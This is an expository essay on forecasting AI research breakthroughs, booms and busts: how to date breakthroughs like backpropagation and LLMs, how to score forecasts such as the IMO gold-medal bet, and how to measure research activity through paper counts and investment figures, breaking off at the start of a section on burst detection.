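# Forecasting AI research breakthroughs, booms and busts

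## What counts as a breakthrough, a boom and a bust

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines perform tasks for which people need intelligence. AI research has grown in surges since the 1950s. A surge begins when a new technique works well enough to attract researchers, companies and governments, and sometimes funding and interest fall again when the technique disappoints. Funding agencies, investors, students choosing a specialism and people worried about the effects of advanced AI all have reason to predict when the next surge or slump will come. Forecasters use several methods, from counting past breakthroughs to polling experts. Their results depend a good deal on what they count as a breakthrough or a bust, and people use both words loosely.

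Much of the history concerns a rivalry between two kinds of AI system, expert systems and neural networks. An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge, written by hand as if-then rules, to new cases. A neural network is a web of simple units, usually in layers, joined by links with numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

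The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop held at Dartmouth in 1956, according to *Deep Learning in Science* (2020). *Between the Booms* (2024), a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, covers much of what followed. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, a neural network with a single layer of 512 adjustable weights that learned to sort images from a 400-pixel camera. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how few patterns a single layer could recognise, and neural networks dropped out of mainstream AI. Expert systems took off in the 1980s, and *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates of about $1 billion invested in them in 1985, but the market collapsed around the end of the decade. Meanwhile, in 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey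 Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers by passing the output error backwards to correct each weight. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest and beat every rival by a wide margin. Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design on which LLMs rest, in 2017, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made an LLM available to the general public.

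### Four meanings of "progress"

"AI progress" may mean that systems can do more than before, that researchers are doing more research, or that the field is getting more attention or more money. People conflate these because they tend to rise together in a boom. They don't always do so, and the arrival of ChatGPT is a good example.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics, puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $360.7 billion in 2021, $253.3 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023. Investment fell 44% in those two years, even though ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Anyone looking only at investment in 2023 would have concluded that AI was in decline, but research on LLMs was about to grow rapidly. Senator counted the papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement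 of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). There was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Investment recovered to $253 billion in 2024 and reached $581.7 billion in 2025.

The investment figure combines private investment, minority stakes, public offerings, and mergers and acquisitions. Mergers and acquisitions fell from about $175 billion in 2021 to $82 billion in 2023, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the total. Companies were spending less on buying each other, which has little to do with whether a laboratory could pay its researchers. In 2024, corporate investment grew by about a quarter, while the number of AI publications in computer science grew by 6.3%, to roughly 258,000, according to Stanford HAI.

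### The main terms

A *breakthrough* is a new technique or result that changes what many researchers in a field work on, or what its systems can do. AlexNet did both. It outdid programs whose specialised algorithms other teams had refined for years, and by 2024 the paper had more than 150,000 citations. An impressive demonstration may do neither. In 1971 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU answered typed English questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and textbooks reprinted its dialogue for decades. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024, also in Communications of the ACM) that Winograd later conceded he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program was never robust even within its tiny world. It is debatable when backpropagation became a breakthrough, because it mattered enormously in the end but neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

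A *paradigm shift* is a larger change, in which a new approach replaces a field's dominant one. The idea comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarises, a paradigm gives scientists both their puzzles and the tools for solving them. Puzzles that resist solution are "anomalies". If enough scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can ever deal with them, the field enters a crisis, and if a rival then supersedes the paradigm, that is a scientific revolution. Kuhn's account fits AI imperfectly, because AI researchers are trying to build something rather than explain something, as physicists are. An AI paradigm gets into trouble mainly when its systems stop improving or nobody can make them profitable.

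Kuhn's term also doesn't specify how broad an approach must be to count as a paradigm. Everyone would call the move from hand-written symbols to neural networks a paradigm shift. Dhar, in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), counts the arrival of pre-trained models as another, because it turned AI from a set of separate applications into a general-purpose technology that users configure for their own ends. On a stricter reading, pre-trained models still belong to the neural network paradigm, and the Transformer was a breakthrough within that already dominant paradigm. Neither reading is wrong, but a forecaster's estimate of how often paradigm shifts happen will depend on which one they use.

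A *boom* is a period in which papers, people or money in a field grow much faster than before, and a *bust* is a sustained fall in one of those measures after a boom. Because the measures diverge, a claim that a bust happened means little without a specified measure. It also needs a minimum duration for a "sustained" fall. The investment slump of 2021 to 2023 was a bust if two years of decline are enough, but not if three are required.

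*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvy, 2018) divides the history of AI into three booms, a division it borrows from Japanese AI researchers. The first two ran their course between 1956 and 1996, and the paper observes that busts have always followed the booms. This observation is based on only two cases, since the third boom was still under way. The pattern is a reason to take the possibility of a bust seriously, but it is very weak evidence of when one will come.

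*AI winter* is the usual name for a bust in AI funding and interest. The phrase was already in use in 1984, when the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott opened a panel at the AAAI conference by describing a worst case for the next five years. In the published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he imagines that the American military's big computing programme collapses, Japan's rival programme makes no progress, every startup fails, large companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything related to AI. McDermott added that he did not think this very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". According to Haigh, it was happening much as McDermott had described before the end of the decade.

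Even that winter has no single end date. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, while mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books were still falling in 2010. Yet the technology improved, and by the end of the 1990s people could dictate continuous speech to a home computer and banks were using neural networks to read the figures on cheques. The renaming that McDermott had foreseen partly explains the mismatch. Rule-based programs continued to sell as "business logic", and neural-network researchers preferred to call their field machine learning, so a count of the words "artificial intelligence" missed both. Whether there was an earlier winter in the 1970s is disputed, and Haigh took up the question in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023).

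### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast specifies an event, a date, a probability and a *resolution rule*, a written test, fixed in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true. Many well-known predictions about AI lack at least two of these. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would have the technical capability to take over any human function in an organisation. He gave a date, and by 1985 he was plainly wrong. But he gave no probability, so nobody can measure how wrong he was, and he gave no test for "technical capability" that could have decided the matter if the outcome had been less clear.

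A much better example concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for an event on which their views differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a 2022 post, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, and gave Yudkowsky's figure as over 16%. Christiano required that the AI be built before the contest and work within the contestants' time limits. The public challenge that gave them the idea also required the developers to release the program openly before the first day. Yudkowsky objected to that condition, but stood by his number for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

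In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. The model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, according to the announcement, which Willison reproduces in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The event happened under Yudkowsky's wording. Under Christiano's, it also matters whether OpenAI had finished the model before the contest began, and readers of the original post argued about whether the result counted. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold betting market on the same question, Christiano identified the difference between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO" as the largest source of confusion. Both men had thought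 about the wording far more than most forecasters do, but a difference of a few months in the deadline still made the result unclear.

The usual mark for a forecast of this kind is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Treating the two forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, the scores are:

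- if an AI won gold: Christiano (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846, Yudkowsky (0.16 − 1)² = 0.706;
- if no AI did: Christiano (0.08 − 0)² = 0.006, Yudkowsky (0.16 − 0)² = 0.026.

Yudkowsky therefore scores better than Christiano if the gold counts, although someone who had answered 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten them both. This result is weak evidence, because events with a true probability of 8% happen about one time in twelve, and a Brier score becomes informative only when it averages over many forecasts. Christiano had suggested that a gold medal should double the weight a reader gives to Yudkowsky relative to him, because 16% is twice 8%, and that no gold should raise his own relative weight by about a tenth (92% against 84%). When a commenter objected that neither man had put much work into the question, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to adjust the weights less.

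### Rates and alarms

The simplest way to arrive at a number like 8% is to start from a *base rate*, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. Computing one requires a *reference class*, the set of past cases to count, and the choice of class can matter more than any later refinement. If only backpropagation, AlexNet and the Transformer count as breakthroughs, there have been three in the 70 years since Dartmouth, or about 4% a year. Adding the perceptron, expert systems and ChatGPT doubles the rate to nearly 9%. If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance of at least one breakthrough in the next ten years is about 35% with the short list and 59% with the long one.

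That result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. A *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet, and it can change from year to year. More researchers and faster computers might raise the hazard rate of a breakthrough. A long run of failures might mean the problem is harder than people thought, in which case a forecaster should lower the estimate as the years go by.

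Some methods give no probability and only flag that a topic is about to take off or that a boom is about to end. Two figures measure how good these flags are. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that came true, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the method flagged. If a method flags 20 research topics, 5 of them surge, and 10 topics surged in all, its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. A method can easily score well on only one of the two. For example, a commentator who predicts an AI winter every year will have perfect recall but low precision, because most of the predictions will be wrong.

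Someone who wants to forecast the next breakthrough or bust, or to judge another person's forecast, has these questions to answer, and the later answers lean on the earlier ones:

1. In what year did each past breakthrough happen, and by what test?
2. How fast have papers, people and money grown or shrunk, and how far can the counts mislead?
3. Which of the supposed busts took place, and in which measure?
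4. What chance of a breakthrough do past rates alone imply?
5. How far should trends in computing power, data and performance move that estimate?
6. Can anyone pick out a rising research topic before most of the field has noticed it?
7. How good have experts and practised forecasters been at predicting AI breakthroughs?
8. What would the end of the present boom look like, and how likely is it in a given year?
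9. Which of these things can nobody usefully forecast?

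## How to date a past breakthrough

Anyone who wants to know how often breakthroughs happen has to put a year on each of them, and most breakthroughs have several plausible years. A technique can wait decades between its first description and its general use. Five kinds of date are worth keeping apart:

- *first idea*: someone describes the technique, possibly for an unrelated purpose;
- *first working demonstration*: someone builds a system with it that does what earlier systems could not;
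- *first win on a public test*: it beats rival techniques in an open contest or on a shared set of problems;
- *mass adoption*: a large share of the researchers in a field start working with it;
- *official recognition*: a prize committee or learned society honours the people behind it.

For neural networks these dates stretch over about half a century.

### Neural networks: 1970, 1986, 2012 or 2019

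To train a neural network, a programmer must know how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The obvious way to find out is to nudge one weight, run the network again, and repeat this for every weight. AlexNet had 60 million weights, so a single round of adjustments would have taken about 60 million runs. Backpropagation gets the same information by working backwards from the error once. The mathematician Phil Wolfe observed in 1982 that a calculation of this kind usually costs only about 1.5 times as much as a single run, a remark quoted by Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*

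Several people found this shortcut independently. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described it in his 1970 master's thesis, where he used it to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long computation. He published some of the results in English only in 1976, and got little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank also mentions a chemical engineering application from about five years before the thesis. Linnainmaa did not write about neural networks. Paul Werbos was apparently the first to apply the method to them efficiently, in 1981, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. In an earlier timeline, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber dated backpropagation to 1970, plus or minus "a decade or so", which is probably as precisely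 as the first idea can be dated here.

The famous paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, came later. *Nature* received it on 1 May 1986 and published it on 9 October. In it, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) acknowledged that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently discovered variants of the procedure. They demonstrated it on tiny problems. One network learned to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, which took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. Another learned the relationships in two family trees from 100 of the 104 facts about them, and then got the remaining four right. It did so because units in the middle of the network had come to represent useful features that nobody had supplied, such as which generation a person belonged to.

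Whether backpropagation was a breakthrough in 1986 depends on whom one asks. Hinton recalled in a 2018 interview that for psychologists an algorithm that could learn representations "was a big breakthrough". He also recalled that backpropagation later lost ground in machine learning because support vector machines, a rival method for sorting examples into classes, did better at recognising handwritten digits, which had been the classic example of backpropagation doing well. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes both remarks. Neural networks were good enough to read cheques for banks from 1996, but most computer scientists had no strong reason to switch to them.

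The ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, changed their minds. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Neither used a deep neural network. In 2012 the best entry using the older methods scored 26.2%, so those methods had stopped improving. AlexNet, which its makers entered as SuperVision, scored 15.3%. People usually quote that figure, but ImageNet's official results show that this version had extra training images. With only the organisers' images, AlexNet scored 16.4%, which was still almost ten percentage points ahead.

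The year 2012 marks a first win in image recognition, and other fields have other dates. According to an account Haigh repeats in *Between the Booms*, Hinton launched a summer project at Microsoft in 2009, and within months he and two graduate students had matched a speech recognition system the company had worked on for more than a decade. A historian of speech recognition could reasonably date the breakthrough to 2009.

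Mass adoption of deep learning dates from 2013 in image recognition and from 2014 or 2015 in computer science generally. The contest's organisers report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks. According to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the number of entries that ran on graphics processors, the chips that made AlexNet practical, rose from 4 in 2012 to 110 in 2014. For computer science as a whole, *(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms* (2020) searched the titles and abstracts of papers on the preprint archive arXiv for "machine learning", "neural networks" and "deep learning", and found a marked rise only after 2014. *Deep learning, deep change* (2018) compared arXiv papers from before and after 2012 and found that deep learning had gained ground in virtually every computer science subject. These findings are compatible, because a comparison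 of two long periods can't show which year the growth began.

Official recognition came last, on 27 March 2019, when the Association for Computing Machinery gave its Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, to Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for breakthroughs in deep neural networks (ACM, 2019). It was the award for 2018, so even the prize could be dated to either year. Prizes are a poor guide to when a breakthrough happened. Judea Pearl received the same award in 2011 for work on probabilistic reasoning that he had collected in a 1988 book.

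### Language models: 2017 or 2023

The idea behind LLMs is much older than the 2017 publication of the Transformer, to which most people would date them. In the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM worked on speech recognition, using statistics on which words tend to follow which in English text to guess what a speaker had said. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. LLMs also learn which words are likely to come next, but with much more powerful methods. A strict first-idea rule would therefore date language models to the 1970s, only a few years after Linnainmaa's thesis, and a forecaster using it would conclude that almost nothing had happened since. To be usable, the rule has to limit how distantly related an earlier idea can be and still count as the first.

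Dating a breakthrough by its adoption gives a much later date. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used software to extract keywords from the 80,814 main-track papers that five leading AI conferences accepted from 2017 to 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords through 2022, compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

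The conferences also grew, from 2,445 papers in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic's share of papers is a fairer measure than its paper count. Language models accounted for less than 4% of the papers in 2022, about 8% in 2023 and 19% in 2025. If a breakthrough is dated to the first year its share exceeds 5%, which is one way to define mass adoption, the date for language models is 2023, six years after the Transformer. A list of breakthroughs made in 2021 would have included language models if it used the date of first publication, but not if it used the date of mass adoption.

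The number of papers on diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture step by step, jumped at about the same time. Such papers were almost absent from these conferences before 2021. Khanbayov and Kurban count 128 in 2022, 757 in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025, and they trace the rise to a 2020 paper. The 5% rule again gives 2023. But the share of diffusion papers fell slightly in 2025, from 11.8% to 10.6%, even though the count rose, so whether a topic appears to be still growing can depend on which measure is used.

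Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. This nearly ninefold increase amounts to 31% a year, but the conferences themselves grew by 30% a year. Reinforcement learning's share of papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore treat it as ordinary growth, and language models and diffusion models as abrupt transitions. They note that reinforcement learning sped up in 2024 and 2025, and think this may be because researchers had begun using it to train LLMs, in which case a breakthrough in one topic can inflate the count for another.

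The 5% rule does not help date the rise of reinforcement learning, which was already above the threshold in the first year of the data. If interest in it had jumped in 2015, for example, these counts would not show it. Any rule based on counts can only date a surge that starts after the data begin.

The counts also depend on the choice of keywords. The figure of 3,720 covers every keyword that contains "language model", whereas the single label "large language models" had about 1,296 papers in 2025. The 1,202 papers on reinforcement learning include specialised varieties, and the plain label had about 595. Researchers also rename their topics. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, "large language models" went from 5 papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025, but "pre-trained language models" had peaked there in 2021. Some of the apparent surge came from people using a new name for work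 they were already doing, but most of it can't have, since the broad count, which includes both names, also rose sharply.

### Do revolutions have dates?

Kuhn's theory suggests that a paradigm shift should be easier to date than this, since a crisis separates the old paradigm from the new one. In his account, scientists mostly do normal science, extending the scope and precision of a paradigm they take for granted. In the narrowest sense, a paradigm is an *exemplar*, a solved problem that everyone accepts as a model for solving others.

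Image recognition in 2012 fits Kuhn's account rather well. The older methods had stalled, one result, AlexNet, served as the exemplar, and nearly everyone in the contest switched within a year. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the AlexNet paper, describes in its prologue how the leading computer vision conference had earlier rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators, on the grounds that a system built on neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers were judging a new approach by the standards of the old one, as Kuhn would have expected.

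*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) argues that researchers who commit to a type of model also commit to a view of which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Neural networks do best with a great deal of data and computing power, while support vector machines and some other methods often do better on small data sets. As standards changed after 2012, the field paid more attention to tests with plenty of data and computing power, such as ImageNet, which seems important in retrospect partly because neural networks won it. The date of a "first win on a public test" is therefore less objective than it looks, because the winners' success affects which test people remember.

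Dotan and Milli also point out a limit to the comparison with Kuhn. A type of model is not a theory, so no observation can refute it. When a neural network fails, its supporters can adjust its design or blame a shortage of data or computing power. They may turn out to be right, as they were about the disappointment of the 1980s, which Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed to too little labelled data and far too little computation. But supporters of a method that never recovers can offer the same excuse, so a forecaster can't tell from the excuse alone whether a method will recover.

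Historians object, more basically, that the turning point looks sudden only in hindsight. Haigh describes the revival of neural networks as gradual, and most of it took place outside the elite AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Many of the people involved were engineers or psychologists. Rumelhart worked in psychology, and the neural network specialists Haigh interviewed at Manchester University in 1994 had trained in physics and electrical engineering. Their professor called neural networks the latest of AI's "islands of success", although Rosenblatt had been building them in the 1950s. The standard textbook of the mid-1990s devoted one of its 27 chapters to them.

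AI researchers turned from hand-written rules to probability before they turned to neural networks. Pearl's work was part of this shift, as was statistical parsing, which uses large bodies of text to train programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. By about 1992, statistical parsing had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language processing. The end of rule-based AI can therefore be dated either to this turn to probability or to when neural networks became dominant, about twenty years later.

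This seems to me a stronger objection to dating a breakthrough in "AI" than to dating one in a particular field. The ImageNet contestants changed methods in a year, but that date is no longer accurate when people extend it to psychology, speech and language.

### Hindsight selection

Lists of breakthroughs are also likely to favour the ideas that won, because the people who write them, usually long afterwards, tend to be students and colleagues of the winners. Some accounts come from the winners themselves. Krizhevsky and colleagues call their own success an "overdue paradigm shift", and Schmidhuber's timeline has his own 1991 system in its title. These accounts may be accurate, but few people write a comparable history of a technique that faded.

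A careful observer in 1996 would have listed artificial life as a recent breakthrough, but hardly anyone would today. Its practitioners simulated living things in software. In the early 1990s, many people were excited about Tierra, a system in which self-reproducing programs mutated and competed for processor time. In a 1996 textbook chapter, the philosopher Andy Clark named artificial life as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. He used the term broadly, to include insect-like robots and programs that "evolve" solutions. Haigh writes that artificial life then fizzled as a unifying discipline.

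A list of past breakthroughs suffers from *hindsight selection* if it contains only cases that turned out well. This biases forecasts by making researchers look less prone to fads than they are, because the list leaves out the times when many of them took up something that led nowhere. It also makes a currently fashionable technique look more likely to last than it is, because every technique on the list lasted and those that didn't were excluded.

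The opposite error is to miss techniques that have not succeeded yet. A list from 1975 would have omitted backpropagation, although Linnainmaa had already written his thesis. An essay on the *backstory of backpropagation* notes that scientific credit usually goes to the last person to reinvent something, because after a famous enough paper nobody needs to invent it again. Any list based on eventual fame will therefore be too short for recent years.

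The remedy is to compile the list from sources written at the time, such as textbooks, conference programmes and survey articles, and to keep the failures on it. These sources over-represent ideas that were fashionable, but a forecaster needs to know how often such ideas last.

### A procedure

The dating can be fairly mechanical once the forecaster has settled on the question:

1. Choose the kind of date that matches the forecast. If the question is what researchers will be working on in 2030, use mass adoption. If it is when someone will publish an important new idea, use first publication.
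2. Write the rule down before looking up any dates, including the field, the measure and the threshold, for example "the first year in which the topic exceeds 5% of papers at these five conferences".
3. Collect candidates from sources of the time, and include those that later faded.
4. Apply the rule to every candidate. Where the evidence allows only a range of years, record the range, and where the data start too late, leave the case undated.
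5. Repeat the exercise under a second rule and report both results.

The table below does this for neural networks and language models. If the gap between the two dates is the typical wait for a breakthrough, a gap of 47 years implies a 1 in 47 chance each year. The last column gives the chance of at least one breakthrough in ten years at the implied rate.

| Dating rule | Neural networks | Language models | Gap | Ten-year chance |
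|---|---|---|---|---|
| First publication of the key technique | 1970 | 2017 | 47 years | 19% |
| First well-known working demonstration | 1986 | 2017 | 31 years | 28% |
| Mass adoption | 2013 | 2023 | 10 years | 65% |

The same two breakthroughs give a ten-year chance anywhere from 19% to 65%, and the rows differ only in what the date marks. The time since the last breakthrough also changes, from nine years to three, which matters to anyone inclined to think that the next one is overdue. However, a single gap is too little data for a forecast, and the adoption dates come from different tests, since one is a majority of contest entries and the other a 5% share of papers.

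The choice of rule doesn't affect a simple count over the whole history of AI, because every date in the table falls within the 70 years since Dartmouth. It matters most in short windows, where a different rule can move a breakthrough in or out. From 2007 to 2026, dating by first publication gives two breakthroughs (the Transformer in 2017 and the diffusion paper of 2020), or 10% a year, while dating by mass adoption gives three, or 15% a year. The corresponding chances of at least one breakthrough in ten years are 65% and 80%.

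A forecaster who uses adoption dates should also allow for the delay between publication and adoption. Language models reached 5% of conference papers six years after the Transformer paper, and diffusion models reached that share three years after the 2020 paper. If those delays are typical, any topic that surges by 2030 may well be based on a paper that has already been published.

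## How to measure the rise and fall of research activity

Dating a breakthrough by its adoption and deciding whether a boom has ended both require counting papers. The answer can depend on which set of papers is used, how the papers on the topic are identified, and what the total is compared with.

Stanford HAI estimates that AI made up 40.9% of computer science papers in 2024. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, put the share at over 55% in 2025. Both used papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. One year of growth can't explain the gap, because Lu and colleagues found that the share had risen by only about two percentage points a year since 2017. The estimates probably differ because they define AI differently. Stanford HAI uses a program that compares each title and abstract with a list of 15,000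 topics. Lu and colleagues sorted OpenAlex's topic labels by hand into AI, systems and theory, and counted QR codes and banknote recognition as AI. Either definition works for following a trend, but combining the 2024 figure from one source with the 2025 figure from the other would make AI's share appear to jump 14 points in a year.

### Which papers and which words

In 2024, journals published about 124,000 AI papers and conferences about 62,000, according to Stanford HAI, and researchers posted another 62,500 in online repositories such as arXiv. A count of conference papers therefore covers only about a quarter of the literature. But conferences publish on a fixed date, their reviewers have already removed much of the weak work, and new AI methods often appear there first. This makes conference papers useful for studying what leading researchers work on, though a broader database is better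 for measuring the size of the whole field.

The easiest way to find papers on a topic is to search their titles, but this misses many of them. Senator found 19 application papers in the "Expert Systems" category of the 1983 AAAI conference, and only six had "expert" in the title. In 1984 it was two out of six, so a title search would have had a recall of about a third in both years. Searching abstracts finds more papers but is less precise, because authors like to mention fashionable topics in papers about something else. Any search is worth testing on papers already sorted by hand, as these were by the conference.

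A classifier avoids the need to choose keywords but has its own difficulties. Stanford HAI reports that machine learning was the most common AI topic in 2024, at 37%. But its classifier labeled about 196,000 of 258,000 AI papers as machine learning, which is 76% of papers. The percentages differ because a paper can have several topic labels, and the 37% is machine learning's share of the roughly 529,000 labels across the ten topics that Stanford HAI lists.

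### Shares, new names and late records

A topic's share of papers is a fairer measure of research activity than its number of papers, because conferences grow. NeurIPS, now the largest machine learning conference, published 90 papers at its first meeting in 1987 and has 7,896 in its main track in 2026, according to *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), a review published by the cloud computing company Nebius. A topic with one paper in 1987 and 88 in 2026 would have about the same share in both years.

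A topic's share can fall even if nobody has left the topic, because shares must add up to 100% and a surge in one topic reduces the share of others. When language models surged after 2022, for example, another topic could easily have lost a tenth of its share while its researchers published more than ever. Evidence of a bust is more convincing if both the count and the share have fallen.

The number of papers a conference accepts also depends on its organisers. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, a rate similar to earlier years. As long as that rate holds steady, the number of accepted papers is a fair guide to the number submitted. The 2026 figure would then imply about 32,000 submissions. NeurIPS (2026) also accepted 102 workshops for this year's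 meeting, up from 63 on its 2025 fact sheet, but the conference has three host cities this year instead of two, and the organisers say the number accepted in each city depended partly on how many rooms it had. Counting submissions avoids this problem, but rejected papers are often submitted to another conference, so a total across conferences counts some papers twice.

Counts also need to be corrected for changes of name. Before counting, the forecaster should list synonyms for the field, such as "machine intelligence", "decision support" and "optimization", which Senator mentions as substitutes for "AI" in a slump. The forecaster should then plot the old and new names together. If one falls as the other rises and their sum stays level, researchers have only changed what they call their work.

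Finally, data for the most recent years are nearly always incomplete. Stanford HAI's 2026 report stops at 2024 for papers, and warns that even the 2024 figures by type of publication may shift, because many papers appear in a repository before a journal or conference publishes them. The report's count of notable AI models, which the research group Epoch AI selects by hand, fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Some of this decline of a fifth may disappear, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list. A forecaster can leave out the last year or two, or compare a database's records for 2025 as they stood at the end of 2025 with its records for 2024 as they stood at the end of 2024, so that both years are equally incomplete.

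### The latest figures

The newest yearly changes show how much depends on the measure. All the rows come from Stanford HAI except those on NeurIPS.

| Measure | Year before | Latest year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science | 243,000 (2023) | 258,000 (2024) | +6% |
| NeurIPS main-track papers | 5,290 (2025) | 7,896 (2026) | +49% |
| NeurIPS workshops | 63 (2025) | 102 (2026) | +62% |
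| Newly funded AI companies | 2,050 (2024) | 3,499 (2025) | +71% |
| Corporate investment in AI | $253 billion (2024) | $582 billion (2025) | +130% |
| Notable AI models | 98 (2024) | 95 (2025) | −3% |

None of these numbers suggest that AI research is in a bust. But a forecast that "AI activity will grow by at least 20% next year" could turn out true or false depending on which row is used to measure activity.

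The investment figure is the most volatile, partly because a few deals dominate it. Stanford HAI counts 28 private deals of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI's $40 billion round was about 12% of private investment in 2025. The number of newly funded companies is steadier, because even a very large deal adds only one company to the count. The size of a fall also depends on which kinds of investment are counted. In the slump of 2021 to 2023, private investment, which goes to startups and other unlisted companies, fell by 28%, much less than total investment. The figures also leave out a lot of spending, including what large technology companies spend on their own data centres and an estimated $184 billion that Chinese government funds put into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

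### Expert systems and LLMs at AAAI

Incomplete data can be enough to show that a topic is growing faster than the conference where it appears. Senator counted the AAAI titles that mention LLMs and found two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. He gives no totals for the conference, so his counts don't give exact shares. But LLM titles clearly outgrew AAAI, which would have had to grow 132-fold between 2023 and 2025 for their share to stay level. If the conference grew by 30% a year, as Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences did, the LLM share rose about 78-fold from 2023 to 2025 and nearly tripled from 2024 to 2025.

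The expert systems boom is harder to see in the same conference. The "Expert Systems" category shrank from 19 application papers in 1983 to six in 1984, so a forecaster relying on that count would have announced a bust several years before the market collapsed. By the 1990s expert systems had disappeared from AAAI titles. This was partly a real decline and partly a move to a sister conference, Innovative Applications of AI (IAAI), which in 1989 began to publish papers about systems already in use.

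Senator writes that research interest in LLMs dwarfs anything in the heyday of expert systems. In numbers of papers it certainly does, but he also points out that the early AAAI conferences were much smaller. For IAAI he gives totals as well as title counts, which makes a comparison of shares possible:

| IAAI year | Papers | "Expert" in title | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 32% |
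| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 22% |

In 2025, four of the nine papers on deployed applications (44%) named LLMs in their titles. That is only slightly above the highest yearly share for "expert". If titles with "knowledge" also count, as in "knowledge-based system", the share for expert systems reached as much as 69% in 1993. By this measure, LLMs are about as common among deployed applications as expert systems once were. But the samples are tiny, and a 95% confidence interval for the underlying LLM share in 2025 runs from about 14% to 79%.

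The table also shows that papers about working systems are a late indicator. The share for "expert" was still 31% in 1994, several years after the market had collapsed, presumably because companies take years to build a system, put it to use and write about it.

### Burst detection

The shares for "expert" jump about so much that it is hard to say by eye whether the word ever had a surge. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised a method for such cases, originally to organise his own e-mail. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, assumes that a topic is always in one of two states, ordinary or burst, and looks for the most economical account of when it switched. For papers that arrive in yearly batches, it works like this:

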